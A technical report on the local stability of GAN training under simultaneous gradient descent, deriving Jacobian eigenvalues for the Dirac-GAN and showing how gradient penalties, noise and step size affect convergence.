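# Local stability of simultaneous gradient descent in GAN training, and how gradient penalties change the eigenvalues of the Jacobian

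## GAN training as a dynamical system

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator scores samples as real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method. Training succeeds when the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real ones, so that the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

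The two networks in a GAN have opposed objectives and no common loss function to descend, as an ordinary network does, and their parameters can converge, cycle indefinitely or diverge. Near an equilibrium, the outcome depends mostly on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the training dynamics. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) observes that theoretical work on GAN training has so far concentrated on this local question. A common way to make the eigenvalues more favorable to convergence is to add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss. This term grows when small changes to a sample sharply change its score.

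Developers now also use adversarial training to compress diffusion models, which build an image over many steps, into generators that need one step or a few. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several such methods for video. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained one-step text-to-image generators with a single adversarial loss, and they call the gradient penalty R1 "a staple of stable GAN training".

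### The objective

Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and ψ for the discriminator's. The generator maps noise z to a sample G(z), and the discriminator maps a sample x to a real number D(x). In the notation of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, the objective is

L(θ,ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))],

with the left expectation over noise and the right one over real data. The generator's updates lower L and the discriminator's raise it. Since f is an increasing function, the discriminator raises L by giving generated samples high scores and real samples low ones. Many papers use the mirror image, in which real samples score high. Changing the sign of D turns one version into the other.

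The standard choice is f(t) = −log(1+e^(−t)). If p(x) = 1/(1+e^(D(x))) is the probability that x is real, L becomes E[log p(x)] + E[log(1−p(G(z)))], the original objective of Goodfellow and colleagues. They proved that, for networks able to represent any function, the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. At this optimum, p is 1/2 everywhere, D is 0 everywhere, and L equals 2f(0) = −log 4. Near this optimum, f'(0) = 1/2 scales the influence of each network on the other, and f''(0) = −1/4 scales the curvature of the discriminator's objective.

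Their proof does not show how real training behaves, because it assumes that updates change whole functions and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, point out that real training instead adjusts finitely many parameters and changes both networks a little at a time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a second generator loss, now known as the non-saturating loss, because the original gives weak gradients while the generator is still poor. In this report's notation, the generator maximizes E[f(−D(G(z)))]. With this loss the game is no longer zero-sum, but Nagarajan and Kolter note that the Jacobian at equilibrium is the same for both losses.

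The Wasserstein GAN uses f(t) = t, so L is the difference between the average score of generated samples and that of real ones. For this difference to measure a distance between the two distributions, the discriminator must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two scores never differ by more than the distance between the two samples. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) enforces this constraint roughly by clipping every weight to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, a method it calls "clearly terrible". Because f'(0) = 1 and f''(0) = 0, the networks remain coupled, but the discriminator loses the curvature that the standard loss gives it at the balance point.

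### From training steps to a differential equation

In simultaneous gradient descent both networks step at the same moment, each using the current parameters of both:

(θ,ψ) ← (θ,ψ) + h·v(θ,ψ), with v(θ,ψ) = (−∇θL, ∇ψL).

Here h is the step size and v is the gradient vector field. Practitioners often alternate between updating the discriminator and the generator instead of updating both simultaneously. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, took one discriminator step and then one generator step in their experiments.

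Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, read the simultaneous update as Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation. If k steps of size h count as a stretch of time kh, then shrinking h towards zero gives

d(θ,ψ)/dt = v(θ,ψ).

This system is autonomous, meaning that the direction of motion depends only on the current parameter values. It leaves out the noise from estimating gradients on small batches of data.

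A learning-rate schedule makes the system non-autonomous, because the right-hand side becomes s(t)·v(θ,ψ). In the differential equation, a factor common to both networks changes only the speed along each trajectory, so rescaling time removes it. A schedule on the penalty coefficient is more serious because it changes the vector field itself, and therefore the Jacobian. The GAN baseline in *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), for example, uses gradient penalties whose coefficient falls linearly from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. An eigenvalue computed for one value of the coefficient then describes the system only at that point in training, which is useful if the schedule is slow compared with the motion of the parameters.

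Momentum keeps a running sum m of past updates, m ← βm + v and (θ,ψ) ← (θ,ψ) + hm, where β < 1. The parameters and m together determine the next step, so the system remains autonomous, but its state is twice as large and its Jacobian has twice as many rows and columns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with momentum. In addition to momentum, Adam stores a running average of squared gradients. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) used Adam with momentum switched off but kept the average of squares. Results about plain simultaneous gradient descent therefore carry over to such training only with some care.

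### Equilibria and local Nash equilibria

An equilibrium of the dynamics is a point (θ*,ψ*) where v is zero. Both gradients vanish there, so neither network moves. A local Nash equilibrium is a point where neither network can improve its own objective by a small change made alone:

L(θ*,ψ) ≤ L(θ*,ψ*) ≤ L(θ,ψ*) for all θ near θ* and all ψ near ψ*.

Every local Nash equilibrium of a smooth game is an equilibrium of v, because a network with a nonzero gradient could improve its objective by a small change in its parameters. The converse is false. For example, if each network has one parameter and L = θ² + 2θψ + ψ²/2, both gradients vanish at the origin. With ψ = 0, the generator minimizes L = θ² at θ = 0, as a Nash equilibrium requires. With θ = 0, however, L = ψ²/2 has a minimum at ψ = 0, where the discriminator needs a maximum, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous gradient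 descent still converges to the origin from nearby points if the steps are small enough, as the eigenvalues computed below confirm.

*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) constructs a family of such points that includes this example. Nagarajan and Kolter state in a footnote that the two notions of equilibrium coincide for min-max games. This does not hold in general, but their theorems are unaffected because they concern points where the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs zero on that data.

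A local Nash equilibrium can also fail to attract nearby trajectories. For L = θψ, the origin is a Nash equilibrium because each network's objective is flat when the other's parameter is zero, but under the differential equation the parameters circle the origin. Proving that a point is stable is therefore separate from proving that it is a Nash equilibrium, and a GAN result may establish only one of the two.

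### The linearization theorems

Let u be a small deviation from an equilibrium. Then v = Ju + r(u), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of v at the equilibrium, and r(u) shrinks faster than u. If we ignore r, each eigenvalue μ = −a + ib of J contributes a motion proportional to e^(μt). The size of this motion is proportional to e^(−at), and it rotates at angular speed b.

By the linearization theorem, r does no harm if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. A matrix with this property is a Hurwitz matrix, and the equilibrium is then locally exponentially stable: trajectories that start close enough approach it at an exponential rate. LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* has a short proof. When J is Hurwitz there is a positive definite matrix P with JᵀP + PJ = −I, and V = uᵀPu serves as a measure of distance from the equilibrium. Along a trajectory,

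dV/dt = −‖u‖² + 2uᵀPr(u).

Close to the equilibrium, r(u) is much smaller than u, so the negative term is larger in magnitude than the term containing r(u), and V keeps decreasing. If instead some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable.

The stability result is local, so the proof guarantees only that it holds in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. That neighbourhood may be very small, and Huang and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a GAN is inside it early in training.

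When the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear terms don't determine whether nearby trajectories approach the equilibrium or move away from it, so the outcome depends on r. *Structural stability* (Orloff, 2024) illustrates this with three systems. All have x' = y, and y' is −x in the first, −x − y³ in the second and −x + y³ in the third. The Jacobian at the origin is the same in all three, with eigenvalues i and −i. However, the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rates 0, −2y⁴ and +2y⁴ respectively, so the trajectories circle the origin in the first system, spiral in in the second and spiral out in the third.

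In GANs, too, the Jacobian at the equilibrium does not always determine whether training converges. Mescheder and colleagues studied the Dirac-GAN, which has one parameter per network. They found that the parameters circle the equilibrium under the standard loss and converge to it extremely slowly under the non-saturating loss, although both losses have the same Jacobian at the equilibrium.

Convergence of this kind is slow because the restoring force shrinks faster than the distance to the equilibrium. In the system with −y³, averaging over a full turn gives R² ≈ 1/(1/R₀² + 3t/4), where R is the radius at time t and R₀ is the starting radius. From R₀ = 0.1, the radius takes about 400 units of time to halve and about 1,600 more to halve again, whereas each halving would take the same time if convergence were exponential.

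A parallel theorem covers training in discrete steps. Let F be the map that takes the current parameters to the next ones. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of F at a fixed point has modulus below 1, iterates that start nearby converge to that point, and their distance from it after k steps shrinks roughly like the k-th power of the largest modulus. The point is unstable if any eigenvalue has modulus above 1, and the theorem does not determine stability if the largest modulus is exactly 1. The criterion applies to any optimizer if the state includes the optimizer's memory as well as the parameters. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026), for example, uses it for Adam.

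### The step-size bound

For simultaneous gradient descent F is the identity plus h·v, so its Jacobian is I + hJ, and each eigenvalue μ of J becomes 1 + hμ. With μ = −a + ib,

|1 + hμ|² = (1 − ha)² + h²b² = 1 − 2ha + h²(a² + b²).

This is below 1 exactly when h(a² + b²) < 2a. So training in small steps converges locally if a > 0 and

h < 2a/(a² + b²)

for every eigenvalue. Mescheder and colleagues derived the bound in *The Numerics of GANs* in an equivalent form. It also settles what discrete steps do to an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. With a = 0 and b ≠ 0 the squared modulus is 1 + h²b², which exceeds 1 for every positive h. The differential equation may circle or even converge slowly, but simultaneous gradient descent moves away from the equilibrium at any constant step size.

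If an eigenvalue −a + bi lies only slightly to the left of the imaginary axis, training can still converge, but slowly. The best step size for a single eigenvalue is a/(a² + b²), half the stability bound. Each step then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by |b|/√(a² + b²), which is close to 1 when a is much smaller than |b|.

| Eigenvalue | Largest stable step | Best step | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
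|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | about 117 |
| a = 0.001, b = 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.004 | about 1.15 million |

Adding an imaginary part to an eigenvalue of −0.1 cuts the largest stable step size by a factor of 26. Making the real part a hundred times smaller then cuts it by nearly another factor of 100. Convergence then takes about ten thousand times as many steps, because each step is shorter and the attraction to the equilibrium is also weaker. A network has many eigenvalues but only one step size, so the eigenvalue that requires the smallest step sets the limit. It therefore matters how far a penalty moves the eigenvalues to the left, not merely whether they cross the imaginary axis.

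With momentum coefficient β, each eigenvalue μ produces two multipliers ρ, the roots of ρ² − (1 + β + hμ)ρ + β = 0, and both must have modulus below 1 for local stability. When β = 0, the roots are 1 + hμ, as without momentum, and zero, which doesn't affect stability.

### Why two players produce rotation

Rotation cannot occur near the minimum of an ordinary loss function. The vector field is minus the gradient of a single function, so J is minus the matrix of that function's second derivatives. This matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, and a real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. So b = 0, and the bound becomes h < 2/a for the largest a, which means that the direction of greatest curvature limits the step size.

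For a GAN, write Lθθ and Lψψ for the second derivatives of L in each network's own parameters, and Lθψ and Lψθ = (Lθψ)ᵀ for the mixed ones. Then

```
J = ( −Lθθ   −Lθψ )
    (  Lψθ    Lψψ )
```

The mixed blocks have opposite signs because one network descends L while the other climbs it. J is therefore the sum of a symmetric part, made of the diagonal blocks, and an antisymmetric part, made of the mixed blocks. An antisymmetric matrix on its own has purely imaginary eigenvalues and generates pure rotation. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) conclude more generally in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that learning dynamics in games need not be gradient flows, and so can end in periodic orbits.

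With one parameter per network, set p = Lθθ, q = −Lψψ and c = Lθψ. The eigenvalues are

−(p + q)/2 ± √((p − q)²/4 − c²),

and they are complex whenever the coupling |c| exceeds |p − q|/2. A real 2×2 matrix is Hurwitz exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant positive, which here means p + q > 0 and pq + c² > 0. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) applies this test to one direction of the data at a time. In the example L = θ² + 2θψ + ψ²/2 the values are p = 2, q = −1 and c = 2, and the eigenvalues come out at −0.5 ± 1.32i. The coupling keeps rotating the parameters out of the discriminator's unstable direction and into the generator's stable one, where they lose more distance than they gained.

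If Lθθ is positive definite and Lψψ is negative definite, J is Hurwitz regardless of the coupling, because the real part of each eigenvalue is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the symmetric part. GANs usually don't meet this condition. When the discriminator scores every sample 0, L equals 2f(0) for every generator, so the generator's objective is flat and Lθθ is zero. All the damping must then come from the discriminator's block and reach the generator through the coupling. In the 2×2 case with p = 0, the eigenvalues are ±ic if q is also zero. If c is nonzero, any positive q gives both eigenvalues a negative real part.

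Extra state variables can also add damping if they feed back into the updates. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) keeps a moving average of the generator and adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards it. With one parameter per network, this gives a 3×3 Jacobian. If the penalty weight is zero, the average adds one negative eigenvalue and the original pair stays on the imaginary axis. If the weight is positive, all three eigenvalues have negative real parts.

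### The input-gradient penalty

An input-gradient penalty acts directly on the discriminator's block. It uses ∇ₓD(x), the rate at which the score changes as the sample x changes with ψ fixed, which is a different gradient from the ∇ψL that drives training. R1 is (γ/2)·E[‖∇ₓD(x)‖²] over real samples, where γ is the penalty strength, and R2 is the same expression over generated samples. The discriminator then maximizes L minus R1, R2 or both, while the generator still minimizes L. These penalties are called zero-centered because they penalize any nonzero slope. WGAN-GP, the method of Gulrajani and colleagues, instead adds 10·E[(‖∇ₓD‖ − 1)²] at random points on the lines between real and generated samples, which pushes the slope towards 1. Huang and colleagues prefer zero because, once the generator matches the data, any remaining slope in the discriminator pushes the generator away from the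 data again. Gradient penalties require extra computation, since training must differentiate ∇ₓD again with respect to ψ. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) avoids this by approximating R1 and R2 with finite differences on a quarter of each batch, with no observed loss of performance. R1 does not depend on θ, so it enters J only through the discriminator's block. Where ∇ₓD is already zero on the data, the gradient of R1 with respect to ψ is also zero, so adding R1 leaves the equilibrium in place but can change its eigenvalues.

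## An example solved by hand: the Dirac-GAN with and without a gradient penalty

The Dirac-GAN has only one parameter per network, so its Jacobian is a 2×2 matrix and we can calculate the eigenvalues exactly by hand. Mescheder and colleagues devised it as a counterexample in which training never converges without a penalty but does converge with a zero-centered gradient penalty.

### The setup

All the real data sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator ignores its noise input and always outputs the point θ. The discriminator is the linear function D(x) = ψx, so ψ is its slope. The name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point. The real sample scores D(0) = 0 whatever the slope, the generated sample scores ψθ, and the objective becomes

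L(θ,ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0).

In this example, a linear discriminator is as good as any other. If θ ≠ 0, increasing ψθ brings L as close as we like to f(0) = −log 2 under the standard loss. If θ = 0, L is 2f(0) = −log 4 for every slope. The difference, log 2, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between two separate points. Mescheder and colleagues note that a discriminator able to represent any function would give the same divergence, up to constants. No finite slope attains the upper limit when θ ≠ 0, so a best discriminator exists only when θ = 0.

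Differentiating L gives the gradient vector field

v(θ,ψ) = (−ψf'(ψθ), θf'(ψθ)).

Since f' is never zero, v vanishes only at θ = ψ = 0. As in the earlier example L = θψ, this point is a Nash equilibrium at which changing one network's parameter alone leaves that network's loss unchanged.

### Circles in continuous time

A second differentiation, evaluated at the origin, gives the Jacobian:

```
J = (   0     −f'(0) )
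    ( f'(0)      0   )
```

The Jacobian has trace 0 and determinant f'(0)², so its eigenvalues are ±i·f'(0), or ±0.5i for the standard loss. They do not depend on the curvature f''(0). In a general GAN, this curvature damps the discriminator by penalizing nonzero scores on the data, but here the score at the data point is zero for every slope, so the curvature adds no damping.

Eigenvalues on the imaginary axis leave the outcome to the nonlinear terms, so we need to look at the full equations. They turn out to conserve the squared distance from the equilibrium:

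d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = 2θ·(−ψf'(ψθ)) + 2ψ·θf'(ψθ) = 0.

Every trajectory is therefore a circle around the origin, however far out it starts. The angular speed is f'(ψθ), which is close to 1/2 near the origin, so a turn on a very small circle takes 4π ≈ 12.6 units of time. A turn on a circle of radius 2 takes about 20.6. Both parameters change slowly where ψθ is positive, because the discriminator correctly gives the generated sample a high score there and f' is small.

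### Why the slope is steepest at the data

Suppose training starts with the generator at θ = 1 and a flat discriminator, ψ = 0. The slope ψ grows at the rate θf'(ψθ), which is positive as long as the generator is to the right of the data. As the slope grows, it drives the generator left, towards 0. The slope is therefore greatest when the generator reaches 0, where ψ = 1 because θ² + ψ² is conserved.

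The generator is therefore moving at about half a unit of distance per unit of time when it reaches the data, and it passes through. The slope begins to fall only then, because θ is now negative. It falls to zero when the generator has reached −1, then turns negative and drives the generator back towards the data, where the generator overshoots again.

A weight on a spring behaves the same way, moving fastest through its rest position. Here θ corresponds to the weight's position and ψ to its velocity. Close to the equilibrium, eliminating ψ from the two equations gives the spring equation θ'' = −f'(0)²θ, where the primes on θ stand for time derivatives.

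The same fault appears if the generator starts exactly on the data while the discriminator's slope is nonzero. L is then 2f(0) for every ψ, so its gradient with respect to ψ is zero. Nothing flattens the slope, and the slope pushes the generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues regard this as typical of GANs whose data occupy a thin set, such as a surface in the space of all images. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions that lead off the surface without changing its score for any real image.

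### Outward spirals in discrete steps

Simultaneous gradient descent follows the tangent to the circle instead of the circle itself, so each step ends slightly farther out. One step changes the parameters to θ − hψf' and ψ + hθf'. When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

new (θ² + ψ²) = (1 + h²f'(ψθ)²)·(θ² + ψ²).

The factor exceeds 1 for every step size h and every starting point except the equilibrium. The instability therefore occurs far from the equilibrium as well as near it, and no constant h removes it.

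Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + h²f'(0)²). For h = 0.1 this factor is about 1.00125, so the distance grows about 3.5 times over 1,000 linearized steps. With h = 0.01, covering the same 100 units of time takes 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by only about 13%. A short run with small steps can therefore appear to circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

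Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, explain the gap between the circle and the spiral with backward error analysis. This method looks for a slightly altered differential equation that tracks the discrete steps more closely than the original does. For the Dirac-GAN the altered equation no longer conserves the squared distance, which now grows at the rate

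d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = h·f'(ψθ)²·(θ² + ψ²).

The trace of the altered Jacobian is h·f'(0)² instead of 0, so finite steps act like negative friction with a strength proportional to the step size. If the two networks are updated in turn instead of simultaneously, the eigenvalues of the update stay on the unit circle for moderate steps.

### The non-saturating loss

When the generator maximizes f(−ψθ) instead of minimizing f(ψθ), the vector field becomes

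v(θ,ψ) = (−ψf'(−ψθ), θf'(ψθ)).

The Jacobian at the origin, and with it the eigenvalues ±i·f'(0), stays the same. Away from the origin the two networks now move at different speeds, and the squared distance changes at the rate

d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = 2ψθ·[f'(ψθ) − f'(−ψθ)].

For the standard loss f' is a decreasing function, so this rate is never positive. If ψθ is positive, the generator approaches the data faster than the slope grows. If ψθ is negative, the slope shrinks faster than the generator moves away from the data. In both cases the inward motion outweighs the outward motion.

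The difference in speed is tiny near the equilibrium. There the rate is about 4f''(0)θ²ψ², or −θ²ψ² for the standard loss, which is of fourth order in the distance. Averaging over a turn gives

R² ≈ 1/(1/R₀² + t/8),

where R₀ is the starting distance and R the distance at time t. For large t, R shrinks like 1/√t. Mescheder and colleagues call this rate "logarithmic", although it is a power of t and so faster than anything proportional to 1/log t. It is still very slow. Going from R = 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 79,000 units of time, and the next factor of ten takes a hundred times as long.

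Even this convergence disappears with discrete steps, because the linearized update still multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²f'(0)²). Averaged over a turn, the discrete steps add hR²/4 to R² per unit of time, while the non-saturating loss removes R⁴/8. These rates are equal at R = √(2h). For h = 0.1, the parameters should settle into a loop of radius about 0.45, moving outwards if they start inside it and inwards if they start just outside. The radius shrinks only as the square root of h, so a loop a tenth the size needs steps a hundred times smaller.

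Huang and colleagues instead use a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one through f(D(G(z)) − D(x)). Since D(0) = 0 in the Dirac-GAN, their objective reduces to f(ψθ), which differs from the original only by a constant, so the circles and the eigenvalues are the same. The relativistic loss is meant to keep the generator from missing parts of the data, and they conclude that it needs a gradient penalty too.

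### Adding the penalty

The derivative of D(x) = ψx with respect to x is ψ, at every point. R1 and R2 therefore coincide in this example, and both equal (γ/2)ψ². Subtracting this term from the discriminator's objective adds −γψ to the second component of the vector field:

v(θ,ψ) = (−ψf'(ψθ), θf'(ψθ) − γψ).

The equilibrium stays at the origin, and one entry of the Jacobian changes:

```
J = (   0     −f'(0) )
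    ( f'(0)     −γ   )
```

The trace is now −γ, while the determinant is still f'(0)². The eigenvalues solve μ² + γμ + f'(0)² = 0, so they are

μ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f'(0)²).

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for every γ > 0. The penalty adds a friction term to the spring equation, which becomes θ'' + γθ' + f'(0)²θ = 0. The friction coefficient is γ, and the stiffness f'(0)² is unchanged.

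Mescheder and colleagues conclude that training converges locally if the steps are small enough. For the differential equation, this example allows a stronger conclusion. With the penalty,

d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = −2γψ²,

so the distance shrinks whenever the slope is nonzero. It stops shrinking for an instant when ψ passes through zero, but if the generator is off the data at that instant, the slope immediately becomes nonzero again. The only place where the parameters can rest is the origin, and every trajectory ends there, wherever it starts. Nothing comparable follows for deep networks, where the penalty acts on a far more complicated function.

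With the penalty, the non-saturating and relativistic losses also have these eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues' formula for the relativistic loss mistakenly has f'(0) under the square root, but their matrix gives f'(0)². With the misprint, the eigenvalues for the standard loss would become real at γ = √2 instead of γ = 1.

Damping can also come from the generator's side. With the moving average in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, the Jacobian's characteristic polynomial is a cubic. If the average moves slowly, the cubic approximately factors into a quadratic and a linear term. The quadratic is the one above, with the weight of the self-distillation penalty in place of γ. The linear term gives a real eigenvalue close to minus the update rate of the average. The method therefore damps the rotation about as well as a gradient penalty of the same strength, but the last part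 of the convergence can be no faster than the moving average.

### How strong the penalty should be

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum. Here, as γ grows, the sum changes but the product stays fixed at f'(0)².

While γ is below 2f'(0), the eigenvalues are a complex pair with modulus f'(0). As γ increases from zero, they move along a circle in the complex plane from ±i·f'(0) towards −f'(0), so the rotation slows and the attraction strengthens. At γ = 2f'(0), which Mescheder and colleagues call the critical value, they meet at −f'(0) and the rotation stops. For the standard loss, the critical value is 1. Above the critical value, both eigenvalues are real and their product stays constant, so one approaches zero as the other becomes more negative.

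| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Stable steps | Steps per tenfold reduction at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | none | distance grows |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | h < 0.8 | about 260 |
| 1 | both −0.5 | h < 4 | about 45 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | h < 0.2 | about 920 |

The last column gives long-run rates. The first reduction can take longer, particularly at γ = 1, where the coinciding eigenvalues delay the start.

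The strongest penalty in the table, γ = 10, gives the slowest convergence, although the parameters no longer rotate. The penalty pulls the discriminator's slope ψ toward zero, and the slope quickly settles near the value where this pull balances the discriminator's learning, ψ ≈ f'(0)θ/γ, which is only a twentieth of the generator's distance from the data. The generator moves in proportion to this slope, so it approaches the data at the rate f'(0)²/γ = 0.025, and doubling the penalty would halve that rate.

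A strong penalty also limits the step size h, because the other eigenvalue is close to −γ. At γ = 10, the discriminator's parameter becomes unstable once h exceeds about 0.2. Too strong a penalty therefore increases the number of steps needed, because the generator needs more time and each step must cover less of it.

A penalty above the critical value can slow convergence and restrict the step size as much as one below it. Setting γ = 2.6 gives the eigenvalues −0.1 and −2.5. The slower eigenvalue, −0.1, has the same real part as the pair at γ = 0.2, and the step limit is 0.8 in both cases. However, θ would follow a different path in each case, because the generator keeps overshooting the data with γ = 0.2 but approaches them slowly from one side with γ = 2.6.

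At the critical value, the step h = 2 makes both multipliers 1 + hμ zero, and the linearized system reaches the equilibrium in exactly two steps. This doesn't happen in real networks, because their Jacobians have many eigenvalues that don't all meet at the same γ.

The best γ depends on how the discriminator's parameters translate into slopes, which differs between architectures and changes with the scale of the data, so γ = 1 is not a recommended setting for other GANs either. If the discriminator were D(x) = sψx, with a fixed factor s, the coupling between the networks would be s·f'(0) and the friction would be γs². The critical penalty would then be 2f'(0)/s, which is 10 for s = 0.1.

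### The smallest penalty for a given step

The differential equation converges for any positive γ, but we have seen that finite steps act like negative friction. A penalty has to overcome this before training converges. Below the critical value, the two multipliers 1 + hμ are complex conjugates, so their squared modulus is their product:

|1 + hμ|² = 1 + h·(trace) + h²·(determinant) = 1 − hγ + h²f'(0)².

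This is below 1 exactly when

γ > h·f'(0)².

The general step-size bound 2a/(a² + b²) gives the same result, since a = γ/2 and a² + b² = f'(0)². The altered equation of Rosca and colleagues also gives this result. The steps contribute h·f'(0)² to the trace and the penalty contributes −γ, so, ignoring smaller terms, their sum must be negative for stability.

For the standard loss and h = 0.1, the threshold is γ = 0.025. Convergence is slow just above it. With γ = 0.03, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by only 0.025% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 9,200 steps, compared with about 260 for γ = 0.2.

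γ also has an upper limit, because a strong penalty makes one eigenvalue large and negative. The multiplier 1 + hμ must stay above −1, which requires γ < 2/h + h·f'(0)²/2. At h = 0.1, any γ between 0.025 and about 20 gives local convergence. As h grows, the lower limit rises and the upper one falls until they meet at h = 2/f'(0) = 4. No zero-centered penalty stabilizes the Dirac-GAN at that step size or above.

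### Other discriminators

Much of this depends on the discriminator being linear. Mescheder and colleagues show this with two variations, both of which make the example stable without any penalty.

Their first variation adds a quadratic term, D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x. Every point with θ = 0 and ψ₂ = 0 is an equilibrium, whatever ψ₁ is. If ψ₁ is positive, scores rise on both sides of the data, and the generator moves back towards 0 from either side. The damping now appears in the generator's block of the Jacobian. Apart from a zero eigenvalue along the line of equilibria, the spectrum is the same as for the linear discriminator with a penalty of strength γ = 2ψ₁f'(0). Training never decreases ψ₁, since its rate of change, θ²f'(D(θ)), is never negative. But a large ψ₁ has the same drawback as a large γ, and Mescheder and colleagues warn that the equilibrium may stop attracting nearby parameters if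 the step size is fixed.

In their second variation, the discriminator is D(x) = ψeˣ. The score at the data point is now ψ instead of 0, so any nonzero ψ lowers the discriminator's objective on the data, and the curvature f''(0) appears in the Jacobian. The trace of the Jacobian is 2f''(0) = −1/2, and the determinant is still f'(0)² = 1/4. The eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i, the same as for a linear discriminator with γ = 0.5.

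So the absence of damping depends on the pairing of data and discriminator, and the Dirac-GAN proves only that unpenalized training can fail. Mescheder and colleagues add that discriminators with these helpful properties may be hard to find, or may not exist, for realistic data.

The quadratic equation for the eigenvalues also applies to a richer model. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) studies data made of isolated points in any number of dimensions. The discriminator is a kernel function, a smooth function built from bumps of width σ, and a penalty of strength λ limits its overall norm instead of its input gradient. For one generated point near one data point, with equal probability p and the same step size for both networks, two of the eigenvalues are −λ/2 ± √(λ²/4 − p²/σ²). This is the Dirac-GAN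 formula with λ in place of γ and p/σ in place of f'(0). The corresponding condition on the step size h is λ > h·p²/σ², so a discriminator with narrower bumps needs a stronger penalty or smaller steps.

Their model also covers a case that the Dirac-GAN can't represent, in which the data point and the generated point have different probabilities. The difference adds damping if the data point has the higher probability and removes damping if the generated point does. In the latter case, the equilibrium is unstable at every step size if the penalty is too weak.

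## Noise, Wasserstein losses and nonzero-target penalties on the same example

The zero-centered penalty stabilizes the Dirac-GAN by damping the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues also tried other well-known remedies on this example and found that adding noise to the samples damps the slope in the same way. The Wasserstein loss adds no damping, and penalties with a nonzero target push the slope away from zero, its equilibrium value.

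### Instance noise

Instance noise is independent Gaussian noise added to every sample, real or generated, before the discriminator scores it. Its original purpose was to make the two distributions overlap, so that the divergence between them is well defined. In the Dirac-GAN, noise of standard deviation σ turns the two points into bell curves of equal width, centered at 0 and θ. The objective becomes

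L(θ,ψ) = E[f(ψ(θ + ε))] + E[f(−ψε)],

where ε is the noise. The curves coincide at θ = 0, so the equilibrium stays at the origin.

With noise, a sloping discriminator gives some real samples positive scores and others negative ones. Since f curves downwards, this spread lowers the discriminator's objective, and the curvature f''(0) now appears in the Jacobian:

```
J = (   0       −f'(0)   )
    ( f'(0)   2f''(0)σ²  )
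```

Its eigenvalues are

μ = f''(0)σ² ± √(f''(0)²σ⁴ − f'(0)²).

This is the Jacobian of a zero-centered penalty with γ = −2f''(0)σ², or γ = σ²/2 for the standard loss. The results for weak and strong penalties therefore also apply to noise. For example, the smallest noise variance that makes training stable at step size h is σ² = h/2.

The rotation stops at the critical variance σ² = f'(0)/|f''(0)|, which is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 for the standard loss. As with the critical penalty, two linearized steps of size h = 1/f'(0) = 2 then remove any deviation completely. The matrix of the linearized update is

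```
I + hJ = ( 1   −1 )
         ( 1   −1 )
```

and its square is zero. In the full system a small remainder survives. From θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, two steps with gradients averaged over the noise lead to about θ = 0.0005 and ψ = 0.0005. Mescheder and colleagues describe the convergence at this setting as quadratic, meaning that each new error is at most proportional to the square of an earlier one. In this example the remainder after two steps is even smaller, of third order in the starting distance.

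Noise helps only if the loss has curvature at 0. The Wasserstein loss f(t) = t has f''(0) = 0, so the eigenvalues stay at ±i however strong the noise is.

### A penalty derived from noise

Adding noise to images requires many samples, because random perturbations in thousands of dimensions make the gradient estimates vary widely. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (*Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, 2017) instead derived the average effect of weak noise on the objective and turned it into a penalty.

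Their derivation starts from a Taylor expansion. Averaging a smooth function g over weak noise gives

E[g(x + ε)] ≈ g(x) + (σ²/2)Δg(x),

where the Laplacian Δg is the sum of the second derivatives of g. The first-order term disappears because the noise has mean zero. For the standard loss, g is log p on real samples and log(1−p) on generated ones, where p is again the probability that the sample is real. The two Laplacians are

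Δ log p = Δp/p − ‖∇log p‖²,
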